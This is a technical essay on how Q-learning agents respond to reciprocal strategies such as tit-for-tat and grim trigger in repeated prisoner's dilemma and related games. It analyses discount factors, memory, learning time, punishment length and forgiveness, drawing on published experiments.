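The discount factor can represent patience or the probability of another round. Littman used it both ways in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. He trained players for a simple soccer game with a discount factor of 0.9, then simulated that factor in tests by giving every step a 0.1 chance of ending the game in a draw.

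In a real interaction, the learner's patience and the chance that the game continues are separate quantities, and both may affect whether it cooperates. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and the learner discounts by γ and counts nothing after the game ends. The future term in its update is then, on average, γδ times the value of the next state, so γδ must exceed the threshold. If both are 0.8, each is above the threshold of 2/3, but their product is 0.64, so the learner alternates between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat.

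The chance of another round is part of the game, so the people who set up the game can change it. *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a laboratory experiment in which people played with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0. The continuation probability was 7/8 in some games, for an average of eight rounds, and 1/8 in others, for an average of 1.14. The payoffs match a donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, plus 1 point for each player in every round, so cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns more than defecting if the probability is above 1/4. The experimenters expected participants to learn to cooperate in the long games and to defect in the short ones.

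The reciprocal player can't change the learner's γ. If a programmer has set it to 0.5, the learner will alternate against tit-for-tat even in a game that is almost certain to continue. So the reciprocal player can't simply infer the learner's patience from how long the game is likely to last.

### A known last round

If both players reason ahead, a known last round undoes cooperation all the way back to the first. Against a fixed tit-for-tat player, it only affects the last round itself. The values below are for a learner that doesn't discount at all (γ = 1) and knows how many rounds remain, counting the present one:

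| Rounds left | State C: cooperate | State C: defect | State D: cooperate | State D: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Each row follows from the one above. With two rounds left, for example, cooperating in state C earns 3 and leads to state C with one round left, which is worth 5. The learner cooperates when two or more rounds are left and defects in the last one. With more than two rounds left, the advantage of cooperating over defecting in state C stays at 1. Economics Network's *Lessons from the Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise advises human players facing tit-for-tat to cooperate until the final move and then defect.

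Cooperation survives here because tit-for-tat copies the learner's previous move even in the last round. The learner therefore still has a reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round, since doing so makes tit-for-tat cooperate in the last.

To exploit a known ending, the learner also has to know which round it is in. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) notes that a problem with a fixed number of steps is a special case of the ordinary problem in which the state includes the step number. In a 100-round match, adding the round number would increase the learner's states from two to 200 and its Q-values from four to 400. Each match updates at most one Q-value per round number, so the learner would have to play many matches to fill in the table. A learner that sees only its own last move can't identify the final round, so it can't learn to defect only then.

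The ending can still disturb this simpler learner if its programmer mishandles it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) distinguishes a time limit that is part of the task from one that only stops the training. According to the paper, programmers often mistakenly treat the second kind as a real ending, so the learner makes its last update as if nothing could follow. The paper's remedy is to keep the estimated value of the next state in that update, even though the program never plays from that state.

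The mistake can matter a good deal against tit-for-tat. Suppose a learner with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1 has found the correct values in state C, 30 for cooperating and 29.3 for defecting. It cooperates in the final round and earns 3. If the update leaves out the value of future rounds, the value of cooperating falls to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 3 = 27.3. This is lower than the value of defecting, so the learner defects at the start of the next match unless it happens to explore.

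Limits on what a player can compute may even protect cooperation when everyone knows which round is last. *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that fully selfish players can cooperate in a game of known length if there is a (possibly very large) bound on the complexity of their strategies. A player has to count to 100 to defect only in the last of 100 rounds, but only has to remember one move to play tit-for-tat.

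## What the learner must remember, and what experiments found

A patient learner cooperates with tit-for-tat because defecting puts it in a worse state, but this works only if the learner can tell the two states apart. Littman and Stone tested two Q-learners. Q1 uses its own previous move as its state, so it has the four-entry table of the earlier examples. Q0 is always in the same state, so its table has only two entries, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Both had a discount factor of 0.9, well above the two-thirds that steady cooperation requires, but only Q1 learned to cooperate reliably in the prisoner's dilemma.

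### Patience without memory

With a single state, the update rule becomes

new Q(a) = (1 − α) × old Q(a) + α × [r + γ × V]

where V is the higher of the learner's two entries. The learner always returns to the same state, so it adds the same future value γV to both moves. If cooperating brings an average payoff of r(C) in the round itself and defecting brings r(D), the entries settle around r(C) + γV and r(D) + γV. The difference between them is r(C) − r(D), and γ has dropped out. A Q0 learner with γ = 0.99 therefore ranks the two moves exactly as one with γ = 0 would.

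The average payoffs depend on how often tit-for-tat cooperates, which depends on how often the learner does. With ε = 0.1, the learner departs from its usual move in 5 per cent of rounds. Defecting earns more on average whether the learner usually cooperates or usually defects. If it usually cooperates, tit-for-tat also cooperates in 95 per cent of rounds, so defecting earns an average of 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.8 and cooperating earns 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85. If it usually defects, defecting earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 and cooperating earns 0.05 × 3 = 0.15.

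Q0 can cooperate in every round, which would earn it 3 a round instead of 1, but its estimates mislead it. When it defects on a cooperator, the payoff of 5 raises its estimate for defecting. The punishment comes a round later and lowers the estimate for whatever move Q0 makes then. If Q0 has gone back to cooperating, it earns 0, and its estimate for cooperating falls because of the earlier defection.

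The same calculation for the other three games, again against a reciprocal player that copies the learner's last move, gives quite different pictures:

| Game | Learner mostly cooperates: cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Learner mostly defects: cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.85 | 4.80 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| Chicken | 2.93 | 3.38 | 1.58 | 1.13 |
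| Assurance | 2.85 | 1.95 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Deadlock | 2.95 | 0.05 | 2.05 | 0.95 |

In deadlock, Q0 should cooperate regardless of its habits. In assurance, either habit sustains itself, so chance events early in the game should decide which one Q0 settles into. In chicken, each habit makes the other move more profitable, so neither should last.

A learner can connect a defection with its punishment by remembering the last move, or by crediting each move with the payoffs of more than one round. In *Establishing Reputation Using Social Commitment in Repeated Games*, Crandall and Goodrich compared two learners that did not remember earlier rounds. They played a prisoner's dilemma on a grid, where two agents have to get past a wall with four gates. Heading for the first gate counts as defecting. An agent's reward falls with the number of steps it takes, which gives T = 30, R = 24, P = 15 and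 S = 8. One learner judged each move by that round's reward. It learned to defect against tit-for-tat and earned about 15 a round. The other used the average of that round's reward and the next one's. It learned to cooperate and earned about 22.5, short of 24 because it sometimes explored.

The payoffs explain the difference. Defecting against tit-for-tat gains 6 or 7 in the present round and loses 15 or 16 in the next, so a window of two rounds is long enough to reveal the loss. With the longer window, however, some human opponents found that they could alternate between cooperating and defecting while the learner went on cooperating.

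### Four updates from zero

A learner with the right memory still has to fill in its table, and at first the table favours defection. Take a Q1 learner with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 whose entries all start at zero. Suppose that in its first four rounds against tit-for-tat it happens to try each move once in each state:

| Round | State | Move | Payoff | New estimate | Updated entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
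| 1 | C | C | 3 | 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3 | Q(C, C) = 0.3 |
| 2 | C | D | 5 | 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5 | Q(C, D) = 0.5 |
| 3 | D | D | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | Q(D, D) = 0.1 |
| 4 | D | C | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | Q(D, C) = 0.045 |

The learner now values defecting above cooperating in both states, at 0.5 against 0.3 and 0.1 against 0.045. The correct values favour cooperating in both, at 30 against 29.3 and 27 against 25.3. The learner gets the order wrong because it has not yet learned what the states are worth. In the first three updates the future term is zero, so the learner compares only immediate payoffs, as it would if γ were 0. The fourth update includes some future reward, but less than half a point.

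### How long the learner takes

If the learner acts on this early table, it keeps defecting, and the value of defecting in state D approaches 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Occasionally the learner cooperates at random, which earns it 0 but takes it to state C, where it defects again and earns 5. The value of defecting in state C therefore approaches 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, and the value of cooperating in state D approaches 0.9 × 14 = 12.6. Since 12.6 is more than 10, the learner eventually starts cooperating after each defection, so it alternates between the two moves.

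The learner will usually discover alternating before steady cooperation. While it mostly defects, it can learn the value of cooperating in state C only by cooperating at random twice in a row, which happens about once in 400 rounds. Once it alternates, it is in state C every other round and tries cooperating there about once in 40 rounds. Alternating gives state C a value of 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.3, while the entry for cooperating there approaches 3 + 0.9 × 26.3, or about 26.7. When that entry overtakes the entry for defecting there, the learner settles into steady cooperation. It has then moved from defecting to alternating to cooperating, which are the best patterns of play for learners with low, medium and high discount factors, respectively.

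We can estimate from the update rule how long this takes. Suppose constant defection has already brought its entry to 10, while the entries for cooperating in state D and defecting in state C are still zero. The learner then needs about 29 random cooperations before it starts to alternate, which takes about 580 rounds at ε = 0.1. Next, the entry for cooperating in state C has to climb from near zero to within 0.37 of its limit, because that limit is only 0.37 above the value of defecting. This takes about 41 tries, or some 1,600 rounds. The total is rough, since the entries actually all change at once, but it suggests a learning time in the low thousands of rounds.

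Dividing ε by ten makes random moves ten times rarer, so the process takes about ten times as long. Dividing α by ten lengthens it by about as much, because each try then moves an entry only a tenth as far. With both at 0.01, the estimate rises above 200,000 rounds.

A higher discount factor also slows learning. While the learner keeps cooperating in state C, each update shrinks the distance between the Q-value entry for that action and its final value by a fraction α(1 − γ). At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 this fraction is 1 per cent, so an entry that starts at zero needs about 374 updates to come within 0.7 of its final value of 30. At γ = 0.99 and the same α, the fraction is 0.1 per cent.

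The final margin of 0.7 in state C is safe against tit-for-tat, which never introduces noise, but a randomising opponent could reverse the learner's preference for a while. With α = 0.1, a payoff 3 points below the average lowers an entry by 0.3, and three such payoffs in a row lower it by about 0.8, which is more than the margin.

The learner's own random moves don't affect this margin, because a Q-learner values the next state by its highest entry, as if it would never explore again. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* uses *Expected SARSA*, one of several related methods that do account for exploration. It values a state by averaging over the moves the learner will make there, including random ones. Against tit-for-tat at ε = 0.1, Expected SARSA would raise the advantage of cooperating in state C only slightly, from 0.7 to about 0.75.

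### Littman and Stone's results

Littman and Stone paired Q0 and Q1 with each other and with their two fixed rules: Godfather, which plays tit-for-tat in all four games, and Bully, which commits to a single move. Each match lasted 30,000 rounds, with α = ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and they scored only the last 5,000. By the estimate above, this left Q1 ample time to learn. They ran each match 100 times. The table gives the average payoff per round of the player named at the top of each column, with the standard deviation across runs:

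| Game and learner | Godfather | Bully | Q1 | Q0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, against Q0 | 1.383 ± 0.324 | 1.202 ± 0.011 | 1.156 ± 0.028 | 1.179 ± 0.115 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, against Q1 | 2.947 ± 0.004 | 1.198 ± 0.010 | 1.204 ± 0.085 | 1.169 ± 0.038 |
| Chicken, against Q0 | 2.849 ± 0.010 | 3.375 ± 0.007 | 2.535 ± 0.527 | 2.452 ± 0.703 |
| Chicken, against Q1 | 2.948 ± 0.004 | 3.374 ± 0.007 | 2.868 ± 0.015 | 2.391 ± 0.443 |
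| Assurance, against Q0 | 1.387 ± 0.683 | 2.850 ± 0.009 | 1.537 ± 0.813 | 1.431 ± 0.760 |
| Assurance, against Q1 | 2.805 ± 0.010 | 2.850 ± 0.009 | 1.662 ± 0.846 | 1.927 ± 0.886 |
| Deadlock, against Q0 | 2.808 ± 0.011 | 2.950 ± 0.003 | 2.805 ± 0.009 | 2.804 ± 0.008 |
| Deadlock, against Q1 | 2.805 ± 0.012 | 2.950 ± 0.003 | 2.803 ± 0.010 | 2.805 ± 0.009 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather earned 2.947 points a round against Q1, close to the 3 points for full cooperation. Every other pairing earned between about 1.16 and 1.38, close to the payoff for mutual defection. Godfather was the same program against both learners, and the learners had the same patience, learning rate and exploration rate, so the difference of more than 1.5 points a round comes from whether the learner remembers its last move.

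Exploration fully explains why Godfather earned 2.947 and not 3. If Q1 has learned to cooperate in both states, it cooperates in 95 per cent of rounds, independently of what it did before. Godfather's payoff depends on two consecutive moves of the learner, since it copies the first of them while the learner makes the second:

- The learner cooperates twice with probability 0.9025, and Godfather earns R.
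- It cooperates and then defects with probability 0.0475, and Godfather earns S.
- It defects and then cooperates with probability 0.0475, and Godfather earns T.
- It defects twice with probability 0.0025, and Godfather earns P.

The average is 0.9025R + 0.0475(S + T) + 0.0025P. Since R = 3 and P = 1 in all four games, the average varies only with S + T. This sum is 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, which gives an average of 2.9475, and 2 in assurance and deadlock, which gives 2.805. Littman and Stone measured 2.947, 2.948, 2.805 and 2.805. With agreement this close, failures to learn must have been very rare in every game, if there were any. If one run in a hundred had ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, the average would have dropped by about 0.02.

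#### What happened to the learner without memory

Godfather scored only 1.383 against Q0 in the prisoner's dilemma, slightly more than the 1.15 it would have scored if Q0 had defected except when exploring. The difference is about seven times the standard error, so it isn't chance, though results varied widely between runs. According to Stone and Littman, Godfather got Q0 to cooperate for short periods.

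The update rule suggests how such a period can begin. While Q0 defects, its entry for defecting averages about 12 but drifts down towards 10 whenever the learner goes a long time without exploring. The entry for cooperating, which changes only when the learner cooperates, stays near 11. When the two entries are close, cooperating twice in a row can be enough to make the entry for cooperating the higher one, because the opponent cooperates in the second round and the learner earns 3. The learner then keeps cooperating, and that entry climbs fast. The entry for defecting catches up only through occasional random defections, which earn 5 each. By a rough calculation this takes about 500 rounds, and the learner then goes back to defecting.

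*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) found that when two Q-learners without memory keep exploring, outcomes better than the competitive one occur only in the short run.

In assurance, Godfather's payoff against Q0 averaged 1.387, with a standard deviation of 0.683. This fits the single-state prediction that either cooperation or defection can sustain itself. A run that ended in cooperation would give Godfather 2.805 and one that ended in defection about 1.005, so the mean is what we would expect if about a fifth of the runs ended in cooperation. Q1 cooperated consistently in the same game because it could learn that returning to cooperation after a defection is rewarded a round later.

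In Chicken, Godfather earned 2.849 against Q0 with very little variation, so the pair must have cooperated most of the time in every run. This was surprising because Q0 can't connect a punishment with the move that provoked it. Littman and Stone had no firm explanation, but their preliminary investigation suggested a cycle in which Q0 cooperates for a while, tries defecting and does well at first, is punished, and returns to cooperating, all within a few dozen rounds.

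The payoffs make this cycle plausible. Once Godfather drives straight, Q0 earns 1.5 by swerving and only 1 by driving straight, so the immediate reward favours a return to swerving. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more when Godfather defects. The updates also favour cooperation in chicken. Every punished round lowers Q0's entry for defecting, so it soon stops. Once it is cooperating, it tries defection only about once in 20 rounds, so it is slow to learn that a single defection would earn more. This explains the direction of the result, though nobody seems to have confirmed it by following the Q-values through a run.

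#### Where the simpler rule earned more

Bully earned 3.375 against Q0 in chicken and 3.374 against Q1, the highest payoffs in the experiment. Bully drives straight every time, and the learner swerves except when it explores, so Bully should earn 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375. This strategy works even if the learner has no memory, because the best reply to a constant move is the same in every round. The learner earns about 1.48 against Bully, about half of what it earns against Godfather.

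Littman and Stone wrote that the pairing of Godfather and Q1 reached the highest score in every game except chicken. But in their results, Bully also scored slightly higher in assurance (2.850 against 2.805) and deadlock (2.950 against 2.805). Bully always cooperates in those two games, so it avoids the loss Godfather takes when it punishes the learner's random defections. Rewarding and punishing earned more than committing to a single move only in the prisoner's dilemma, where no constant move makes cooperation the learner's best reply.

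### The discount factor put to the test

Littman and Stone used a single discount factor, but an earlier study, *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996), had varied it. Sandholm and Crites had several kinds of Q-learners play against tit-for-tat and against each other, and reported that all of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (Barto, 1996), the final report of the project behind the study, gives the design and many of the numbers.

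The payoffs were 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, a tenth of those in the running example, which leaves the thresholds unchanged. In the main experiments, each match lasted 300,000 rounds, and the experimenters averaged the results from the last 100 rounds over 100 matches. The discount factor was 0.95. Some learners used a table and saw a window of recent moves by both players. With a window of one round, they had four states, twice as many as they needed against tit-for-tat.

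Other learners stored their Q-values in recurrent neural networks, which feed some of their internal activity back in at the next round and so can in principle retain information from much earlier rounds. These learners also came to cooperate with tit-for-tat, but they needed tens of thousands of rounds, compared with thousands for the tables. A network without this feedback also learned to cooperate. It still received both players' last moves as input, which is all the memory needed against tit-for-tat.

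In a separate experiment, Sandholm and Crites gave a table-based learner 19 different discount factors and ran 100 matches of 100,000 rounds at each. The learner found the best play in all 1,900 matches:

| Discount factors tested | What the learner learned | Range in which theory makes this the best play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.20 | Always defect | Below 1/4 |
| 0.25 to 0.65 | Alternate | Between 1/4 and 2/3 |
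| 0.70 to 0.95 | Always cooperate | Above 2/3 |

This experiment is the most direct test of the claim that the discount factor decides how a learner responds to tit-for-tat. The test was demanding near the boundary. At γ = 0.65, defecting on a cooperator is better than cooperating by only 0.003 in the experiment's units, but the learner still made the better choice every time. At γ = 0.25, always defecting and alternating are equally good, and the learner alternated.

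Sandholm and Crites's learners probably benefited from the way they explored. Littman and Stone's learners departed from their preferred move in one round in twenty, however close the two values were. Sandholm and Crites instead made the chance of each move depend on the difference between the Q-values divided by a "temperature", which started at 5 and fell by 0.1 per cent each round. The learner picks almost at random when the temperature is high, and increasingly favours the move with the higher value as it falls. Exploration stopped when the temperature fell below 0.01, after about 6,200 rounds. Just before that point, a learner whose Q-values differed by 0.003 would still have chosen the better move only about 57 per cent of the time. It therefore kept trying both moves until exploration ended, and then stopped making random moves that would have lowered its score.

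When two of these learners played each other, clear cooperation rarely emerged, even at γ = 0.95. Barto attributes this to each learner's environment changing as the other learned.

### Two states or four

Tit-for-tat and Godfather use only one player's move from the previous round. *A Theoretical Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Masuda and Ohtsuki, 2009) examines how well learners with little memory do against other strategies. Temporal difference methods, which include Q-learning, update an estimate of future reward by comparing it with the next estimate. Masuda and Ohtsuki analysed learners with two and with four internal states. They showed, mathematically and in simulations, that two states are enough for a learner to cooperate with retaliating opponents and to defect against opponents that always cooperate or always defect.

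Opponents that always cooperate are a useful control. They cooperate whatever the learner does, and the learner exploits them. So the learner's cooperation with tit-for-tat depends on the opponent responding differently to cooperation and defection. A general tendency to return kindness can't explain it, and neither can the payoffs alone.

Masuda's *神経回路構造に基づく協力行動の数理モデリング* ("Mathematical modelling of cooperative behaviour based on neural circuit structure"), a summary in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, reports that the two-state learner also played optimally against tit-for-two-tats. That rule punishes only after two defections in a row, so with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a patient player does best against it by defecting every other round. A player can do this by always making the opposite of its own last move, so it needs to remember only one round even though tit-for-two-tats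 looks back two.

The two-state learner did not play optimally against win-stay, lose-shift, but the four-state learner, whose state records both players' last moves, did. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different moves, so a learner whose state records only its own last move can't predict what the opponent will do next. After the learner defects, for example, the opponent will cooperate if it also defected and defect if it cooperated.

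Steering depends on whether the learner can predict the reciprocal player's next move from its state. A designer who doesn't know how much the learner remembers has a reason to choose a rule that depends only on the learner's last move, because responding to it takes less memory. Another drawback of extra memory is that the learner has more Q-table entries to fill.

Masuda and Ohtsuki also found that two of the four-state learners could reach mutual cooperation if their learning rates were small enough. *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2010) treats the resulting slow learning as a weakness of such learners as models of people and animals. A simpler learner, which compares its payoffs with an aspiration level that changes over time, finished learning within one to a few hundred rounds.

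### What later work adds

These results are old, and each comes from small games with a few settings. More recent studies have mostly used the same kinds of learners to study other questions. In *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), each agent has the same two-by-two table as Q1, with its own last action as the state, but the other agents are learning too. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* uses four-state learners with Littman and Stone's settings of α = ε = 0.1. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* comes closer to the original question by placing 49 learners with limited memory among 49 "mentors" that follow fixed strategies. But each learner has many opponents, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of one reciprocal player on one learner.

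The 2001 experiments left open whether a player should steer an unknown opponent or adapt to it. In *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) built learners that led adaptive opponents to stable cooperation and played a best response to fixed ones. Better-known methods managed only one of the two.

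## How severe, how long and how forgiving the punishment should be

Against tit-for-tat, a learner with γ = 0.6 alternates between defecting and cooperating. To get steady cooperation from this learner, the reciprocal player has to punish more, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting for longer.

### How much patience each punishment requires

The longest possible punishment is grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. A learner that defects against it earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(1 − γ), so the discount factor γ must be at least 1/2. At γ = 0.4, Garrido-Merchán calculates that cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 5.67. If γ is below 1/2, no punishment can make the learner cooperate in every round, because grim trigger already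 holds it to 1 a round, the amount it can always get by defecting.

Now suppose that the reciprocal player answers a defection by defecting for k rounds, whatever the learner does in the meantime, and then cooperates again. The learner can't shorten the punishment, so it does best to defect throughout and earn P. Its defection gains T − R at once and costs R − P in each of the next k rounds, so cooperation pays if

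γ + γ² + … + γᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P)

Magazinnik, in *Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, derives an equivalent condition. In the running example the right-hand side is 1, which gives these thresholds:

| Punishment | Smallest γ at which steady cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| One fixed round | None below 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.67 |
| Two fixed rounds | 0.62 |
| Three fixed rounds | 0.54 |
| Five fixed rounds | 0.51 |
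| Grim trigger | 0.50 |

One fixed round of punishment fails because a payoff of 5 followed by 1 totals 6 points, the same as two rounds of mutual cooperation, and the 5 comes first. Tit-for-tat can also punish for a single round, but it works because the learner has to cooperate during that round to end the punishment. The learner then earns 0 instead of 1, so it loses 3 points relative to mutual cooperation instead of 2. If it doesn't cooperate, tit-for-tat keeps defecting.

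A reciprocal player can make the punishment longer and conditional by cooperating only if the learner cooperated in each of the last two rounds. A learner with γ of at least 1/2 then has no reason to start defecting, so this rule deters as well as grim trigger does. After an accidental defection, however, the learner must accept 0 twice before it earns 3 again. That is better than earning 1 forever only if 3γ² is at least 1, which means γ of at least 0.58. If the rule required three cooperative rounds, the learner would need a γ of 0.69 to return to cooperation, slightly more than under tit-for-tat. Magazinnik notes that lengthening such a punishment reduces the incentive to defect. But it also reduces the incentive to return to cooperation, which matters for a learner that sometimes defects by accident.

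### What a random defection costs

Q-learners sometimes defect by accident because they explore. With ε = 0.1, a learner that prefers to cooperate sets off grim trigger after about 20 rounds on average. From then on, cooperating earns it 0 and defecting earns it 1, and no later move can change this. Even a very patient learner then learns to defect. The reciprocal player then averages about 1.2 a round, whereas tit-for-tat averages 2.95 against a learner that cooperates except when it explores.

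Usui and Ueda simulated a learner against grim trigger with payoffs T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, for which the threshold is 0.4. The learner saw both players' last moves, had a learning rate of 0.2, chose at random in 1 per cent of rounds and started with its Q-values at zero. The results are averages over 1,000 runs. At γ = 0.9, the learner came to prefer cooperating after mutual cooperation and defecting after anything else, as it should in theory, though several of its Q-values did not reach their theoretical values. At γ = 0.2, it learned the same preferences, although in theory it should always defect.

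The learner got this wrong because the first defection ends mutual cooperation for good, so the learner can update the value of defecting on a cooperator only once. The value of cooperating is updated every round while both players cooperate. If the value of defecting starts at zero, one payoff of 6 raises it to only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, far below the correct 6.25. The learner still prefers to cooperate in a situation that never recurs, but in the actual game it defects.

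Usui and Ueda then had grim trigger make the wrong move 1 per cent of the time, and the learner found the correct strategy at both discount factors. Their version of grim trigger looks only at the last round, so if it cooperates by mistake and the learner cooperates too, play returns to mutual cooperation and the learner gets another chance to compare the two moves. These mistakes improve learning more than they increase cooperation. Once it has settled on defecting, the learner cooperates about once in 200 rounds, so both players cooperate in the same round only about once in 20,000 rounds. The cooperation that follows lasts about 67 rounds on average. Even the learner with γ = 0.9 would therefore spend well under 1 per cent of its time in mutual cooperation.

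Shorter punishments let the pair recover, but the pair still loses several rounds of cooperation after each accidental defection. Suppose the learner defects at random in one round in twenty and defects during a fixed punishment except when it explores. The reciprocal player then averages 2.70 a round with a two-round punishment and 2.30 with a ten-round one. The learner also earns less than it would against tit-for-tat. A longer fixed punishment is therefore useful only for learners that tit-for-tat can't steer to cooperation, such as one with γ = 0.65, and even then it should be no longer than necessary. Magazinnik describes the same trade-off for players in general, saying that a finite punishment requires more patience than grim trigger but may be preferable if players make mistakes.

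A reciprocal player also can't rely on patience to deter a program that has never experienced the punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 2,048 Q-learning programs in pairs to set prices for two competing firms, where keeping prices high corresponds to cooperating and undercutting the rival to defecting. They then switched off the learning and matched each program with a grim-trigger rule that started out cooperating. The programs were patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, but 77 per cent of them undercut the rule within four periods and never returned to cooperation. Since the programs could no longer learn, the test doesn't show how they would have adapted to grim trigger.

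Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also built two punishing rules by hand and tested them against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods and then returned to a high price. One rule looked only at the rival's last price. It punished for five periods and went back to the high price with the rival, while the other rule, grim trigger, never went back.

### What the learner has to see

A longer punishment is harder to learn from because the learner has to know how much of it remains. Tit-for-tat has two internal states, while a rule that punishes for a fixed number of rounds, k, has k + 1 states, one for cooperating and one for each number of punishment rounds left.

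The learner doesn't see these internal states, but it can infer them from both players' moves in the last k rounds. A two-round punishment requires 16 possible histories and 32 Q-values, and a three-round punishment requires 64 histories and 128 Q-values. Most of these distinctions are redundant. Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved that if two histories differ only in the round before last and the opponent responds to both in the same way, the learner's best response is also the same. A table-based learner still has to fill in the entries separately, because the equivalent histories aren't known in advance.

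A second fixed round of punishment discourages cooperation if the learner sees only its own last move. Suppose it defects by accident and then cooperates again. In the second round of punishment its state is C, just as in normal cooperation, so the payoff of 0 lowers its estimate for cooperating after cooperation. Weighting the payoffs by how often this happens at ε = 0.1 suggests that such a learner needs a γ of about 0.72 to keep cooperating. The longer punishment should have made cooperation easier to obtain, but it would then require a higher γ than tit-for-tat does.

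### How much the reciprocal player can forgive

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the learner cooperates, but also cooperates with some probability q after it defects. Its degree of reciprocity is 1 − q. In the donation game, where a learner cooperates if γ times the degree of reciprocity times b exceeds c, this puts a limit on forgiveness:

q < 1 − c/(γb)

With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the reciprocal player can forgive up to about 63 per cent of defections. At γ = 0.5, the limit falls to a third. Wolfe and Plotkin, who don't discount the future, put the limit at 1 − c/b, or two-thirds for these payoffs.

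The limit is much lower in the running example. A learner that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points now but gains an average of 3(1 − q) points from the response next round. It cooperates only if 3γ(1 − q) is at least 2, so at γ = 0.9 the reciprocal player can forgive at most about 26 per cent of defections.

The forgiveness should be random because a learner can exploit forgiveness it can predict. Against tit-for-two-tats, which forgives every isolated defection, a learner that defects every other round averages 4 in the running example and leaves the forgiving player with 1.5. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes random forgiveness as a way to be generous without inviting this exploitation. When forgiveness is random, the learner can't tell which defections will go unpunished, so it has to judge them by their average result.

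### Mistakes by the reciprocal player

Mistakes weaken the learner's incentive to cooperate, just as forgiveness does. Suppose a tit-for-tat player makes the wrong move with probability η. It then cooperates with probability 1 − η after the learner cooperates and η after the learner defects, so its degree of reciprocity falls from 1 to 1 − 2η. Misreading the learner's last move with probability η has the same effect. In the donation game with γ = 0.9, tit-for-tat can make mistakes in up to about 31 per cent of rounds before the learner stops cooperating.

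If the player also forgives, the two effects multiply and its degree of reciprocity is (1 − q)(1 − 2η). A player that makes errors can therefore forgive a learner less often. With η = 0.1, it can forgive at most 54 per cent of defections instead of 63.

Between two reciprocal players, mistakes are a reason to forgive more. After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other until another mistake breaks the pattern. That mistake is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. The formula for long-run cooperation in *Direct Reciprocity* gives two such players a cooperation rate of exactly one half, however rare their mistakes are. In the running example, each would average 2.25 a round.

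The next table sets this benefit of forgiveness against its cost. It uses the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a learner with γ = 0.9, and a reciprocal player that makes the wrong move 1 per cent of the time:

| Defections the player means to forgive | Degree of reciprocity | Learner's advantage from cooperating | Rounds in which each of two such players cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.65 | 50% |
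| 10% | 0.88 | 1.38 | 92% |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.85 | 97% |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.06 | 98% |

Forgiving 10 per cent of defections brings most of the recovery and leaves the learner with a clear reason to cooperate. Forgiving 60 per cent brings little more recovery and shrinks the learner's advantage from cooperating to 0.06. A learner with accurate Q-values would still cooperate, but at a learning rate of 0.1, the randomness of the forgiveness alone would typically move the Q-values in state D by about a third of a point, so the learner would often prefer to defect.

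Other work on games with mistakes also favours some forgiveness. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó, 2012) studied populations in which strategies with higher payoffs spread. As players become very patient and mistakes very rare, unforgiving strategies earn less than forgiving ones. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compared grim trigger with limited retaliation in a game where players choose how much to cooperate and can revise their choice. When players made mistakes at, for example, 2 per cent of the opportunities to revise, limited retaliation helped them keep their payoffs high. Both results concern players who already have a strategy, so they support using forgiveness to repair mistakes but don't test whether it helps to teach a learner.

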